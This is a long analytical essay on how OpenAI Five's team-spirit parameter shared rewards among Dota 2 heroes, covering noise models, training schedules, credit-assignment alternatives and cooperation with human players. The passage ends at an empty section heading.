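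A very strong team could still have a reason to postpone winning. In the earlier example, ending the game at minute 20 was worth 6.8 points per hero. If a team were farming 2.5 points a minute faster than its enemy, playing on would be worth about 7.3. The team would need to shut the enemy out of most of the map to farm that much faster. Berner and colleagues describe no stalling, and report that OpenAI Five applied pressure effectively when well ahead.

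Berner and colleagues found direct evidence that the reward and the win rate could diverge. While investigating a bug, a team member set to zero 128 of the network's parameters that were left over from an abandoned experiment. This raised the network's win rate against the unaltered version to about 55%, but the shaped reward stayed about the same. They believe this is why training had never found the improvement. That is plausible because, after the subtraction, a 55% win rate is worth an average of half a point per game in the reward for winning, which a slightly worse result in gold or experience could easily cancel out.

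Another drawback is that the average reward in self-play no longer shows whether the system is improving. When the current policy plays both sides, the ten rewards sum to zero at every step, however well it plays. The average can still change in games against older versions, where the current policy controls only one team. This may explain why Berner and colleagues could report a fall in reward during Rerun, when the heroes began buying an item that enemies can pick up if its owner dies.

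OpenAI never published a training run without the subtraction, which is the largest gap in the case for it. Berner and colleagues published experiments on team spirit, the horizon, batch size, the number of heroes and several other settings, but all of them kept the subtraction unless the reward was for winning alone. They acknowledge that they set many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests. One way to test the subtraction would be to train two runs from scratch that differ only in whether they use it, then compare their ratings and how often the teams fight.

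The history of lane assignments is a reason not to take that experiment's result for granted. At one stage OpenAI's heroes moved as a group of five in a single lane and gave up the resources in the other two. The team sensibly thought that this habit helped in the short term but kept the heroes from discovering something better, so it began assigning heroes to lanes and penalizing them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later compared runs with and without the assignments and found that the assignments had little benefit.

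## Why were the heroes selfish first, and did it help?

Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately cared about team spirit τ = 1, where an ally's gold is worth as much to a hero as its own. They started with mostly selfish heroes because a selfish hero gets clearer feedback on what it has just done. Their one experiment on team spirit supports starting low, but they published no test of whether raising it all the way to 1 helped.

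### Clear feedback or the right goal

Suppose a hero lands a last hit on an early creep just as an ally across the map kills an enemy. The last hit is worth about 0.18 raw points under the paper's weights. As in the earlier example, the ally gains 2 points for the kill and the victim loses 1. At τ = 0, the hero receives 0.18 for its last hit and 0.2 from the victim's loss. At τ = 1, when rewards are fully shared, it receives about 0.04 for the last hit and 0.6 from the kill, so the learning algorithm reinforces the last hit mostly because of a kill the hero had no part in.

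Over enough games, the effect of the ally's kills averages out, because they happen about as often when the hero misses its last hits as when it lands them. But the algorithm needs more games to find the small part of the reward that the hero caused. Berner and colleagues describe this problem as gradient variance. The gradient is the direction in which the algorithm changes the network's parameters, and its variance is how much that direction shifts by chance from one batch of games to the next. They found that low team spirit reduces this variance early in training, when the heroes are still learning how to fight.

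Low team spirit can reward a hero for hurting its team, and more training can't fix this. At τ = 0, a hero gains by taking a last hit from an ally who would have made better use of the gold, so with more practice it gets better at taking such last hits.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe the same conflict for any group of learning agents with a common goal. They call a system factored if a move that raises an agent's own reward always serves the common goal too. An agent's reward has high learnability if it depends mostly on that agent's own moves. Giving every agent the group's result as its reward always makes the system factored, but learnability gets worse as the group grows, because everyone else's moves drown out the agent's own. Raising team spirit gives up some learnability to make the heroes' rewards closer to factored.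 (Even at τ = 1, the common goal is the team's lead in points, which isn't quite the same as winning.)

### How much noise do the other heroes add?

A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose the raw reward of each of the ten heroes varies by chance, independently of the others, with the same standard deviation σ. The weights worked out earlier are 1 − 4τ/5 on a hero's own raw reward, τ/5 on each ally's and −1/5 on each enemy's. Independent noise adds up in squares, so the noise from the other nine heroes is

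σ·√(4·(τ/5)² + 5·(1/5)²) = σ·√(0.16τ² + 0.2).

Dividing this by σ and by the hero's weight on its own raw reward gives

√(0.16τ² + 0.2) / (1 − 0.8τ),

which is about 0.45 at τ = 0, 0.61 at τ = 0.3, 1.53 at τ = 0.8 and 3.0 at τ = 1. With complete sharing, then, the noise from the other heroes is three times as large as the noise from the hero's own raw reward.

The model also shows how much experience a hero needs to notice that an action works. That amount is proportional to the variance of the hero's final reward divided by the square of the action's effect on it. In the table below, a value of 1 is the experience needed for a hero to learn an action that raises its own raw reward, if no other hero affected its final reward. Every action changes raw reward by the same number of points. The last column is for an action that earns those points for each of the team's five heroes, as destroying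 a tower does.

| Team spirit (τ) | Raising own reward | Raising one ally's | Lowering one enemy's | Raising the whole team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | never | 30 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 220 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 17 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |

Raising team spirit from τ = 0 to τ = 1 makes individual skills about eight times slower to learn. Most of the slowdown occurs between 0.8 and 1, where the amount of experience needed triples. Team objectives become easier to learn, because each hero still gets the full points for a tower while chance variation in its own gold has less effect on its reward.

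OpenAI Five started at τ = 0.3, where a hero needs eleven times as much experience to learn to help an ally as to learn to hurt an enemy by the same amount. At τ = 0, a hero can still learn to hurt enemies but gets no direct reward for helping an ally.

Subtracting the enemy team's reward also adds noise. Without the subtraction, the other heroes would add no noise at τ = 0, and the ratio at τ = 1 would be 2.0 instead of 3.0. With it, a hero learning an individual skill needs 20% more experience at τ = 0 and twice as much at τ = 1.

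### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the network's own estimate of future reward. PPO compares actual rewards with that estimate, so an ally's reward adds noise only to the extent that the network didn't predict it. The network receives its allies' gold, health and positions as input, and it can probably predict an ally's steady income from creeps much better than the result of a fight. A good estimate could therefore remove much of the noise. The estimate is poor at the start of training, so sharing should add the most noise then and less later. This is another reason to start with a low τ and raise it during training.

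OpenAI's settings also limited how much a surprise affected the evaluation of earlier decisions. The system used Generalized Advantage Estimation with λ = 0.95, so a surprise counted 0.95^k times as much for a decision made k steps earlier. For a decision made 20 steps (2.7 seconds) earlier, it counted about a third as much. An ally's lucky kill therefore added noise mainly to the evaluation of what a hero did in the few seconds before it.

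The heroes' rewards aren't independent either. In a group fight, allies tend to gain or lose together, which makes the noise from sharing worse than in the model. But when two allies compete for a creep, only one gets the gold. At τ = 1 both receive the same reward whoever gets it, so sharing removes that noise.

### The published schedules

OpenAI published four accounts of how it raised team spirit:

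| Account | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of June 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| List of reward weights, June 2018 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI Five, in the later paper | 0.3 | 1 |
| Rerun, in the later paper | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The accounts from June 2018 don't conflict with the later ones, because OpenAI wrote that its announcement described the system as of 6 June 2018, and the training run that produced the final OpenAI Five began on 30 June. However, the two June accounts conflict with each other, perhaps because the announcement rounded the numbers or gave the full range of the parameter. The difference at the upper end hardly matters, since at τ = 0.97 a hero's own raw reward has a weight of 0.224 and each ally's has a weight of 0.194.

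Berner and colleagues don't say when they made OpenAI Five's final increase to τ = 1. It must have been before 28 November 2018, because they mention that team spirit had already reached 1 when they added an item that day. The system therefore trained with fully shared rewards for at least four and a half months before it beat OG.

In Rerun, OpenAI kept team spirit at 0.3 until day 13, when the agent's TrueSkill rating was 210, and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. It was the first of four settings they changed during the run. A week later, at a rating of 232, they began lengthening the horizon from three minutes to six. On day 33 they reduced a bonus for trying varied actions, and on day 42, at a rating of 258, they lowered the learning rate. They call this schedule far from optimized, as it was only their second attempt at a run of this size.

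### OpenAI's experiment

To test the effect of team spirit, Berner and colleagues trained several agents from scratch, each with a different value of τ. The runs were small. They covered only early training, about a week, and used batches of 122,880 timesteps, an eighth of Rerun's. For each agent, they measured how quickly it reached a given rating compared with a baseline agent at τ = 0.3:

speedup = (versions the baseline needed) / (versions this agent needed),

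where a version is a new set of parameters, published after every 32 updates.

Below a rating of 125, the agent with τ = 0 learned fastest. The agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and at ratings of 150 and 175 the agent with 0.5 had the largest speedup. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that τ = 1 would be best later in training, because it rewards what they wanted, but they didn't run the experiment long enough to find out.

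The result fits the argument about noise. Agents that still needed to learn basic skills did best with selfish reward, and the best value of τ rose as they improved. But each value probably had only one run, since Berner and colleagues say they lacked the resources to repeat every experiment. Identical runs usually vary by about 2 TrueSkill points, so chance could explain a small lead, but it is less likely to explain the steady shift towards higher values.

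However, noise may not explain the result. Raising τ to 1 also cuts the value of a hero's own gold, relative to towers and winning, to a fifth. Beginners might learn faster at τ = 0 because gathering gold and experience is the most useful thing for them to practise. Training an agent at τ = 1 with all the Solo rewards multiplied by five could separate the two explanations, because it would restore the balance between gold and towers but leave the allies' noise in place. If that agent still learned slowly, noise would be the better explanation.

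It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the full-size runs. Larger batches average out more noise, so sharing rewards should do less harm. In the noise model, an individual skill needs about eight times as much experience at τ = 1 as at τ = 0, and Rerun's batches were eight times as large as the ones in this experiment. For individual skills, a single update in Rerun at τ = 1 would then have been about as reliable as one in the small runs at τ = 0. The best time to raise team spirit in Rerun may therefore have come earlier than the experiment suggests. Even in the experiment, 0.5 was already doing better than 0.3 by the time the agents reached a rating of 150, while Rerun stayed at 0.3 until 210.

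Each agent in the experiment also kept a fixed team spirit throughout, as far as Berner and colleagues describe. They didn't compare an agent that started at 0.3 and moved to 1 with one that stayed at 0.5 or began at 1. The case for changing team spirit during training rests on which fixed value was ahead at each stage, and an agent that switches values might not behave like an agent trained at either one.

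### Did Rerun show that 0.8 is enough?

Rerun never went above τ = 0.8, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which had trained at τ = 1 for months. This result doesn't by itself show that complete sharing was unnecessary or harmful.

The two runs differed in too many other ways to support this. OpenAI Five started with a network of 43 million parameters and an older version of the game. Over ten months, the team changed the network, its inputs or the rules more than twenty times, and kept training the same agent after each change, a procedure they called surgery. The last major game update came 17 days before the run ended. Rerun had the full network of about 159 million parameters and the final rules from its first day, and the two systems played each other under those rules.

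In other respects Rerun was at a disadvantage. It used less than a fifth as much computing power for training as OpenAI Five and ended with a horizon of six minutes instead of 14. Berner and colleagues think surgery left OpenAI Five stuck at a lower level than an agent trained from scratch could reach. They don't mention team spirit as a cause.

Rerun ended at τ = 0.8 because OpenAI stopped the run early, not because they chose 0.8 as the best final value. They had planned to raise τ to 1, but Rerun overtook OpenAI Five before then, and they had shown what they wanted to show. They believed Rerun would have continued to improve.

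Rerun shows that an agent can surpass the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions without fully sharing rewards among heroes. At τ = 0.8, a hero's own raw reward has a weight of 0.36, more than twice the 0.16 for each ally's. In the noise model, stopping at this value also avoids most of the harm that sharing does to the learning of individual skills.

A direct test would have been fairly simple. Berner and colleagues could have made three copies of Rerun on day 13, trained them with team spirit set to 0.3, 0.8 and 1 respectively, and played them against each other. They tested the horizon this way, but they report no such test for team spirit.

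### Selfish and selfless games at random

Early in their work on team spirit, OpenAI's researchers tried picking τ at random from four values for each training game. The network received the chosen value as input, with each of the four represented by 128 learned numbers. According to Berner and colleagues, the team hoped that playing some games very selfishly and others very selflessly would lead the agent to explore more. After a short time they decided it wasn't helping and turned it off. They give no measurements, so it's hard to tell whether the idea could work with more training.

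Removing the extra inputs from the network was difficult, so the team left them in and always supplied the same 128 numbers. Because these numbers were the same in every game, they carried no information about τ. They only added a constant to the next layer, which already had adjustable constants of its own. Setting the 128 numbers to zero later raised the win rate to about 55%, as the previous section described, but this doesn't show that the agent played better without information about team spirit.

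Berner and colleagues couldn't explain why zero was special. When they changed the 128 numbers in other random directions, the agent always got worse. This is unrelated to whether the heroes should have been more or less selfish.

### The Divine Rapier problem

Another puzzle may have more to do with team spirit. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and any ally or enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five learned to play with it without trouble. In Rerun, which had every item from the start, once the agents began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill rating both fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with Divine Rapier banned, the rating continued to rise.

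Berner and colleagues suggest that the order of events caused the difference. OpenAI Five first encountered Divine Rapier after its team spirit had reached 1, while Rerun encountered it when its team spirit was lower. An item that can suddenly change hands may make rewards too variable for the network to learn to predict.

The weights partly support this. Suppose the item is worth R raw points to whoever holds it. If an ally picks it up, the previous owner's final reward falls by (1 − τ)·R, which is 0.7R at τ = 0.3 and nothing at τ = 1. If an enemy picks it up, that reward falls by (1.2 − 0.8τ)·R, which is 0.96R at τ = 0.3 and 0.4R at τ = 1. The previous owner therefore loses much less under complete sharing. Each of its four allies loses more when an enemy picks up the item, 0.4R instead of 0.26R, so some of the variation in reward moves from the previous owner to its allies.

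This is an exception to the argument for starting selfish. Low team spirit reduces the effect of allies' luck on a hero's reward, but it also makes that reward depend heavily on which member of the team gets something valuable.

Berner and colleagues didn't test their explanation by training an agent from scratch at τ = 1 with Divine Rapier available, and other explanations are possible. OpenAI Five had been training for five months when it first encountered the item, so it was already a skilled player. The team also introduced new features into a growing share of the training games whenever it could, which would have given the agent more time to adapt.

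### Evidence from other games

*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares individual and team rewards more directly, using a football simulator in which a learning team attacked a scripted opponent in one half of the pitch. The team reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. Players could also earn individual rewards for things like good shots, successful passes and keeping the ball.

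At first, players trained only on individual rewards scored many more goals than players trained only on the team reward. After about 15 million steps, the individually rewarded players began to score less, because they had found ways to earn more individual reward that didn't lead to goals. Players trained only on the team reward learned slowly, but by the end of the 50 million steps they matched the best method in the study. This is the trade-off OpenAI described, though here learning from the team reward was slow partly because goals are rare.

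Wang and colleagues also tried a schedule close to OpenAI's, with individual rewards for the first 20 million steps and only the team reward after that. The players' scoring rose again after the switch, but the same approach failed in three smaller tasks. In one, five slow predators chased two faster prey, and the team earned its reward only when at least two predators hit the same prey. After the switch, the predators gradually forgot the skills they had learned, because the team reward came too rarely to maintain those skills.

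OpenAI's heroes didn't face this danger, because OpenAI Five pursued shaped reward to the end. At τ = 1 they still earned points for every unit of gold and every deny, and only the division of the points had changed. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, phases out shaped reward when training partner agents. It gradually reduces the weight on that reward from 1 to 0 over the first 15 million timesteps, so that the final policies pursue only the task's true reward.

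Team reward doesn't always slow learning down. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compares agents trained on Space Invaders with individual rewards and with team rewards only. Team rewards didn't clearly hurt any of the algorithms, including ones in which each agent learned on its own. But Space Invaders has only two players, and the noise from sharing grows with the number of players. In the model above, without enemies, a player who shares equally with one partner needs twice as much experience to learn an individual skill, and one who shares equally with four partners needs five times as much.

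Individual reward can also leave some agents with nothing to learn from. In a pursuit task from *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), several pursuers chased one evader, and each earned reward only for its own captures. When the pursuers were made slower, one of them ended up earning all the reward, and the others slowly lost the ability to catch the evader. OpenAI Five was less exposed to this because all five heroes used the same network, so a skill learned from one hero's experience was available to the rest.

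### Other ways to assign credit

Team spirit applies one number to the whole game, so it treats a last hit that nobody else could have reached the same as one that a hero took from an ally. Other methods estimate what each agent contributed.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, do this with what researchers now usually call difference rewards. If G(z) is the team's result when the agents make the moves z, agent i receives

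D_i = G(z) − G(z with i's move replaced by a fixed default).

The default action might be standing still. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any move by agent i that raises D_i raises G by the same amount, which makes the system factored. Much of what the other agents earned appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves less noise in D_i.

Suppose a hero takes a creep worth 0.2 points while its allies earn 4 points elsewhere. If no ally could have reached the creep, the team would have earned 4 points without the hero's move, so D_i = 4.2 − 4 = 0.2. If an ally would otherwise have taken it, the team would have earned 4.2 points anyway, and D_i = 0. At τ = 0 the hero gets 0.2 in both cases. At τ = 1 it gets a fifth of the team's points, 0.84, in both cases, and also 0.84 if it stands still and lets the ally have the creep. (This leaves out the enemies.)

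When an action affects only the hero's own income, the difference reward is the same as selfish reward, apart from a constant. That helps explain why τ = 0 worked well for beginners, who were learning such actions. Selfish reward gives the wrong incentives once heroes affect one another's income.

Tumer and Wolpert tested difference rewards on 100 agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set. The goal was a set whose errors cancelled out. Agents rewarded with the group's result struggled to learn. The version that used the agent's average move as the default performed best. Its advantage over a simple search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of 20 with 1,000 devices.

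A difference reward compares a hero's move with another move while holding the allies' moves fixed, so the allies' luck matters less. PPO already compares reward with expected reward, but that comparison still includes the allies' unexpected successes. In Dota 2, calculating a difference reward exactly would require replaying the rest of the game for each of the about 100,000 decisions that five heroes make in a full game. A network could learn to estimate it instead.

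In value decomposition, a network learns from the team reward alone to split it into parts. Each agent i has a function Q_i that scores its possible actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts these functions so that their sum

Q_total = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

predicts the team's future reward. Each agent then picks the action with its own highest score, which also gives the highest total. QMIX, a widely used version, replaces the sum with a learned formula in which a higher score for one agent can never lower the total. This has a cost. Such a formula can't fully represent a situation where attacking is good only if an ally attacks too, and bad otherwise.

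According to Wang and colleagues, QMIX and similar algorithms work well in many environments but still struggle when team rewards are rare. QMIX is also a Q-learning method. Berner and colleagues considered Q-learning early in the project, but PPO was the first algorithm to make progress on Dota 2.

Wang and colleagues' own method gives each agent two policies to keep the individual and team goals separate. The individual policy learns from individual rewards and plays the training games. The team policy learns from the team reward in those same games, and it controls the agent after training. Early in training, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual one so that it learns basic skills. That penalty gradually weakens, while another grows and pulls the individual policy towards the team policy. In the football task, this method averaged six goals per evaluation game within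 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million to reach that average. Like OpenAI's schedule, it relies on individual reward first and team reward later, but the team policy never has individual reward as its goal.

*LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent a learned individual reward when the game provides only a team reward. The algorithm adjusts these learned rewards so that agents following them earn more for the team, and nobody has to decide in advance how much to reward a last hit.

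More recently, *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) used a large language model to rank game situations by how well a particular agent was contributing, then used the rankings to train a potential-based reward for that agent. In a small rescue task, an agent earned reward for turning towards the right target, well before the team earned anything for saving a victim. It lost reward when it did nothing useful while its teammate made significant progress. At τ = 1, OpenAI's formula would have given the idle agent the same reward as the teammate that did the work.

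## Did the heroes behave like a team?

People who watched or lost to OpenAI Five agreed that its heroes worked together. Their reports are much weaker evidence that team spirit was the reason, because the heroes were also controlled by five copies of one network, in a game that rewards players for sticking together. Berner and colleagues say the system's style of play is difficult to analyse rigorously, and they report only in general terms what human players said about it.

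### What observers reported

The most direct report is *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018), which Quartz published the day OpenAI announced the system. Gershgorn writes that the bots at first acted selfishly and stole kills from each other, then began to attack as a team as OpenAI increased team spirit. Brooke Chan, an OpenAI engineer, told him that the bots "start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another".

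The reward formula predicts this change. Stealing a kill means landing the final blow on an enemy that an ally was about to finish off. In the earlier example, a kill was worth 2 raw points to the killer. Stealing it therefore raises a hero's final reward by 2·(1 − τ), which is 2 points at τ = 0, 1.4 at τ = 0.3 and 0 at τ = 1.

But as team spirit changed, the heroes also got more practice, and OpenAI lengthened their horizon. A beginner that attacks whatever is nearby will steal kills by accident, and even a selfish hero has reason to keep an ally alive for the next fight if it is skilled and has a long horizon. Neither Gershgorn nor OpenAI reports the number of stolen kills or rescues at different values of τ.

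The professional commentator Blitz played on one of the audience teams that lost to the system in June 2018. OpenAI quoted him in its announcement as saying that it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". He was an expert and didn't praise everything, since he rated the heroes' last-hitting as about average for Dota players. But he had no selfish version to compare them with, and five selfish players with good timing might look much the same to an opponent.

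Reports of how the heroes divided gold are harder to interpret. In June 2018, OpenAI noticed that support heroes, which usually leave gold to their teammates, were getting a lot of gold and experience early in the game. Berner and colleagues write that as the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. Weaker heroes may have learned to leave gold to stronger ones, or strong heroes may kill creeps faster and end up richer even when every hero takes what it can.

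With fully shared rewards, the formula favours neither pattern directly, so the better division of gold is whichever earns the team more later. OpenAI's explanation for the supports' early gold was that it brought the team to its peak damage sooner and helped it win quickly. To find out whether heroes were giving anything up, we would need to know how often a support could have taken a last hit and left it for an ally.

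Chan told The Register, in *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, that the system had learned to give up some of its own vulnerable territory to take some of its opponent's. The whole team makes this sacrifice, and it doesn't require one hero to help another, because even a hero with no team spirit gains when the enemy loses income.

Heroes also moved between lanes early in the game. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in April 2019, hosted by OpenAI team member nadipity, one of the developers said he was surprised by how easily the system had learned this, since changing lanes means an immediate loss of reward. A hero that leaves its own creeps for another lane may be sacrificing reward to help an ally, or it may be going there to collect a kill.

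The heroes' use of wards, items that reveal parts of the map to the whole team, is a counterexample. The network, not a script, decided where to place them. A player in the Reddit session asked why the bots put four wards in the same spot. One developer suggested that the heroes were emptying their item slots to make room for something more valuable. Another thought they had placed wards much better in August 2018. By April 2019, the heroes had been training with fully shared rewards for months, so sharing rewards was not enough to teach them to place wards well. A ward earns no points itself, and its benefits are delayed and indirect, so it is hard for the algorithm to link them to a good placement.

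### Shared reward, shared network, or the game itself

Sharing rewards should make heroes more willing to leave their creeps and join an attack. Suppose a hero farms at the earlier made-up rate of 3.2 points a minute, and joining an attack on an outermost tower takes it away from farming for one minute. Taking the tower gives every hero on the team 2.25 points, including those that stay away. Counting only these points, a hero with τ below about 0.37 should keep farming even if the attack will certainly fail without it and certainly succeed with it. At τ = 1, the minute of farming gives the hero only 0.64 points, so it should join if its presence raises the chance of taking the tower by more than 28 percentage points.

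The shared network could produce teamwork without any of this. Suppose all five heroes need to attack the same one of two equally good towers. If each hero chose at random, all five would agree only one time in 16. If they all followed a policy of attacking the tower with less health, they would agree almost every time, because all five copies receive nearly the same observations. No hero would have to signal to the others or care about their rewards. The policy trained only with copies of itself as teammates, so it could learn to depend on how they respond.

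The game itself also encourages grouping. Five heroes together can easily kill one enemy, so it is dangerous to be alone. In self-play, this danger grows as grouping spreads, because a hero that goes off to farm an empty lane may then meet all five enemies. OpenAI's heroes could therefore have learned to move as a group for purely selfish reasons.

The order of events supports this. The heroes already preferred large group fights early in training, and OpenAI Five started at τ = 0.3. Later, the heroes still relied on group fights but avoided them when they were behind. If sharing rewards had been what brought them together, we would expect them to group less at the start and more later on. (Berner and colleagues don't give dates for these changes, so we can't match them to exact values of τ.)

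The agent trained only on wins and losses doesn't help separate the explanations, because its heroes also shared a reward, a network and a game.

### Predicting who would join an attack

The most detailed evidence of coordination comes from small networks that used the memory of the network controlling each hero. The researchers trained them to predict from that memory whether the hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. This training did not alter the main network, so it had no effect on how the heroes played.

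Berner and colleagues examined these predictions for the first game against OG. For several buildings, the predictions were that all five heroes would join the attack, and all five did. For a few others, the predictions left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map in the replay.

The predictions also changed with events. When two heroes attacked a tower, the predictions for both rose, then fell to zero after the human players chased them away. In another attack, all five heroes were close to destroying a tower when a few defenders arrived. Most of the heroes chased the defenders a fair distance from the tower, and the predictions for those heroes dropped.

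Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tested the method on 1,000 self-play games and found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one example from the OG match, the method predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it.

However, a correct prediction doesn't necessarily reveal a plan. If five heroes are already walking towards a damaged tower, anyone looking at the map could guess what will happen next. Raiman and colleagues could have checked this by training a second predictor on only the visible state of the game, but they report no such comparison. If the predictor that used the network's memory did better, the memory would contain more than a description of the current situation.

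Their results give some evidence about team spirit. Predictions of the team's own attacks reached peak accuracy after about 10,000 versions of the network, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until version 56,000. These version numbers match Rerun's, and Rerun kept team spirit at 0.3 until about version 15,000. If the versions did come from Rerun, the team's attacks became as predictable as they would ever be while each hero's own raw reward still had more than twelve times the weight of an ally's. Organized attacks on buildings apparently didn't depend on high team spirit. But accuracy measures only how well the attacks could be predicted, so the heroes might still have attacked more often, or in larger groups, after team spirit increased.

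### Experiments that could separate the explanations

None of these observations comes from a controlled test of τ. OpenAI's one experiment on team spirit compared how fast agents improved, not how they treated each other. These experiments would address the three explanations separately:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Train copies of the same version at τ = 0.3 and τ = 1 | Heroes at τ = 1 leave more kills and last hits to allies |
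| Shared network | Mix heroes from two separately trained systems of similar strength | The mixed team coordinates worse than either system's own team |
| The game | Train a team at τ = 0 | The heroes still group up and attack together |

Researchers call the mixed-team test cross-play. OpenAI could have approximated it by forming one team from heroes controlled by OpenAI Five and heroes controlled by an equally strong version of Rerun, since both systems could play under the same rules.

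Healing items would be a good way to measure generosity. A hero that uses one on an ally can no longer use it on itself, so neither good timing nor a shared network would explain that choice. OpenAI Five's heroes couldn't use such items on allies until 14 December 2018, after team spirit had reached 1. In Rerun, heroes could do so from the beginning, at both τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8. Berner and colleagues don't report how often heroes used healing items on allies in either run.

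### Playing alongside people

Human teammates are another way to test the shared-network explanation, because a person isn't a copy of the policy. OpenAI also showed a cooperative mode at the OpenAI Five Finals in April 2019, where the system beat OG. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, well-known Dota 2 figures played in teams with three bots.

One of them was Sheever, a commentator whom OpenAI had announced as a guest. She recalled that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", referring to a hero controlled by a bot. She said the bot had tried to help her because it assumed she knew what she was doing, though she didn't. She added that she doesn't often get that kind of trust from human teammates.

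The bot's death may instead have been a failure of coordination. Nothing in the published list of the network's inputs indicates whether a person controls an allied hero, so the bot may have joined a fight as it would have with a copy of itself, and died because Sheever didn't do what a copy would have done.

Raiman and colleagues trained another predictor, which estimated how likely a hero was to die soon and could help decide between these readings. If its estimate was already high when the Viper went in, and staying out would have been safe, a sacrifice becomes more plausible. If the estimate rose only after Sheever made her mistake, the bot probably didn't "expect" to die. They don't report the predictor's estimates for this incident.

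OpenAI described the system's ability to play with people as rudimentary, but also as zero-shot transfer, meaning it worked in a new setting without further training. OpenAI had considered a cooperative match at The International in 2018 but decided against it because it assumed the system would need dedicated training. Its testers said they felt supported by the bots, learned from them and had fun.

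These reports show that mixed teams could function, so the heroes' useful behaviour didn't depend entirely on having four copies as teammates. But they don't show how much coordination was lost. Almost anyone would feel supported by teammates who can beat the world champions, even if those teammates ignored them. The human players could also adapt to the bots. Raiman and colleagues write that in the cooperative game at the Finals, the bots could communicate aspects of their plans to their human teammates, which must have made adapting easier.

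WIN.gg reports that 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode when OpenAI opened the system to the public later that month. During that weekend, a developer wrote in the Reddit session that "we haven't fully researched our coop mode" and hoped the games would provide interesting data. OpenAI planned to publish an analysis that included the cooperative games, but Berner and colleagues' later paper gives results only for the competitive ones.

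### Self-play agents with human partners

Research on a simpler game gives reason to expect that the heroes cooperated less well with human teammates than with each other. In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for every dish they deliver, much like two heroes at τ = 1 with no enemies. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained agents by self-play, then paired them with a model that imitated human play. The agents had done very well with copies of themselves, but with this model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

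They attribute the gap to agents that assume their partner is optimal or similar to themselves. Such agents can settle on conventions that people neither understand nor follow. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Overcooked. When standing below a cooking pot with an onion in hand, some of the separately trained agents usually moved left, while others usually moved up or used the pot. Either habit can work with a partner that expects it.

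*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looked at how well the self-play convention fits human behaviour. In a study with 25 people, an agent using this convention behaved well in about half of the situations where the right move depended on the convention in use. An agent that also knew other conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner.

Self-play is less of a problem with unfamiliar opponents than with unfamiliar partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, but that guarantee doesn't extend to working with an unfamiliar partner. OpenAI Five's record against human teams therefore provides little evidence of how well it cooperated with human teammates.

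Even a fully shared reward doesn't make an agent do what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, but the human player dislikes onions and wants tomato soup. An agent trained only to maximize the game's reward spoiled the person's soup. Team spirit has the same limitation, because it makes a hero value the points OpenAI defined for its allies. A person who wanted to try an unusual strategy might have found the bots less supportive than Sheever did.

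The problem is probably less severe in Dota 2 than in Overcooked, though. In a cramped kitchen with two cooks, one misunderstanding can hold up the whole meal. A Dota hero can help its team a lot on its own by killing creeps and winning fights.

OpenAI Five also trained in more varied conditions than most Overcooked agents. OpenAI randomized the heroes on each team, their items and their starting strength. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues found that training in many different kitchens helped self-play agents work with people, even though the agents never trained with another partner. Varied training may partly explain why OpenAI Five transferred to mixed teams better than its developers had expected.

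Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that varied conditions are not always enough. In one task, two agents earned a reward only if they both went to the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both were new, they did about half as well as agents that had also trained with a variety of partners.

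The researchers then had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent. The agents trained with varied partners in varied kitchens scored highest, and participants rated them more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

Older versions of the policy took part in OpenAI's training only as opponents, so the training varied the opponents but not the teammates. Zhang and colleagues included early, middle and late versions of their agents among the training partners. OpenAI could have done something similar by putting some of its stored versions on the same team as the current one.

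## What would a hero give up to help an ally or hurt an enemy?

A hero's final reward is a weighted sum of all ten heroes' raw rewards, with a weight of 1 − 4τ/5 on its own, τ/5 on each ally's and −1/5 on each enemy's. Dividing another hero's weight by the hero's own, ignoring the minus sign on an enemy's, gives the most raw reward the hero should give up to raise an ally's raw reward by one point or lower an enemy's by one point.

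### The exchange rates

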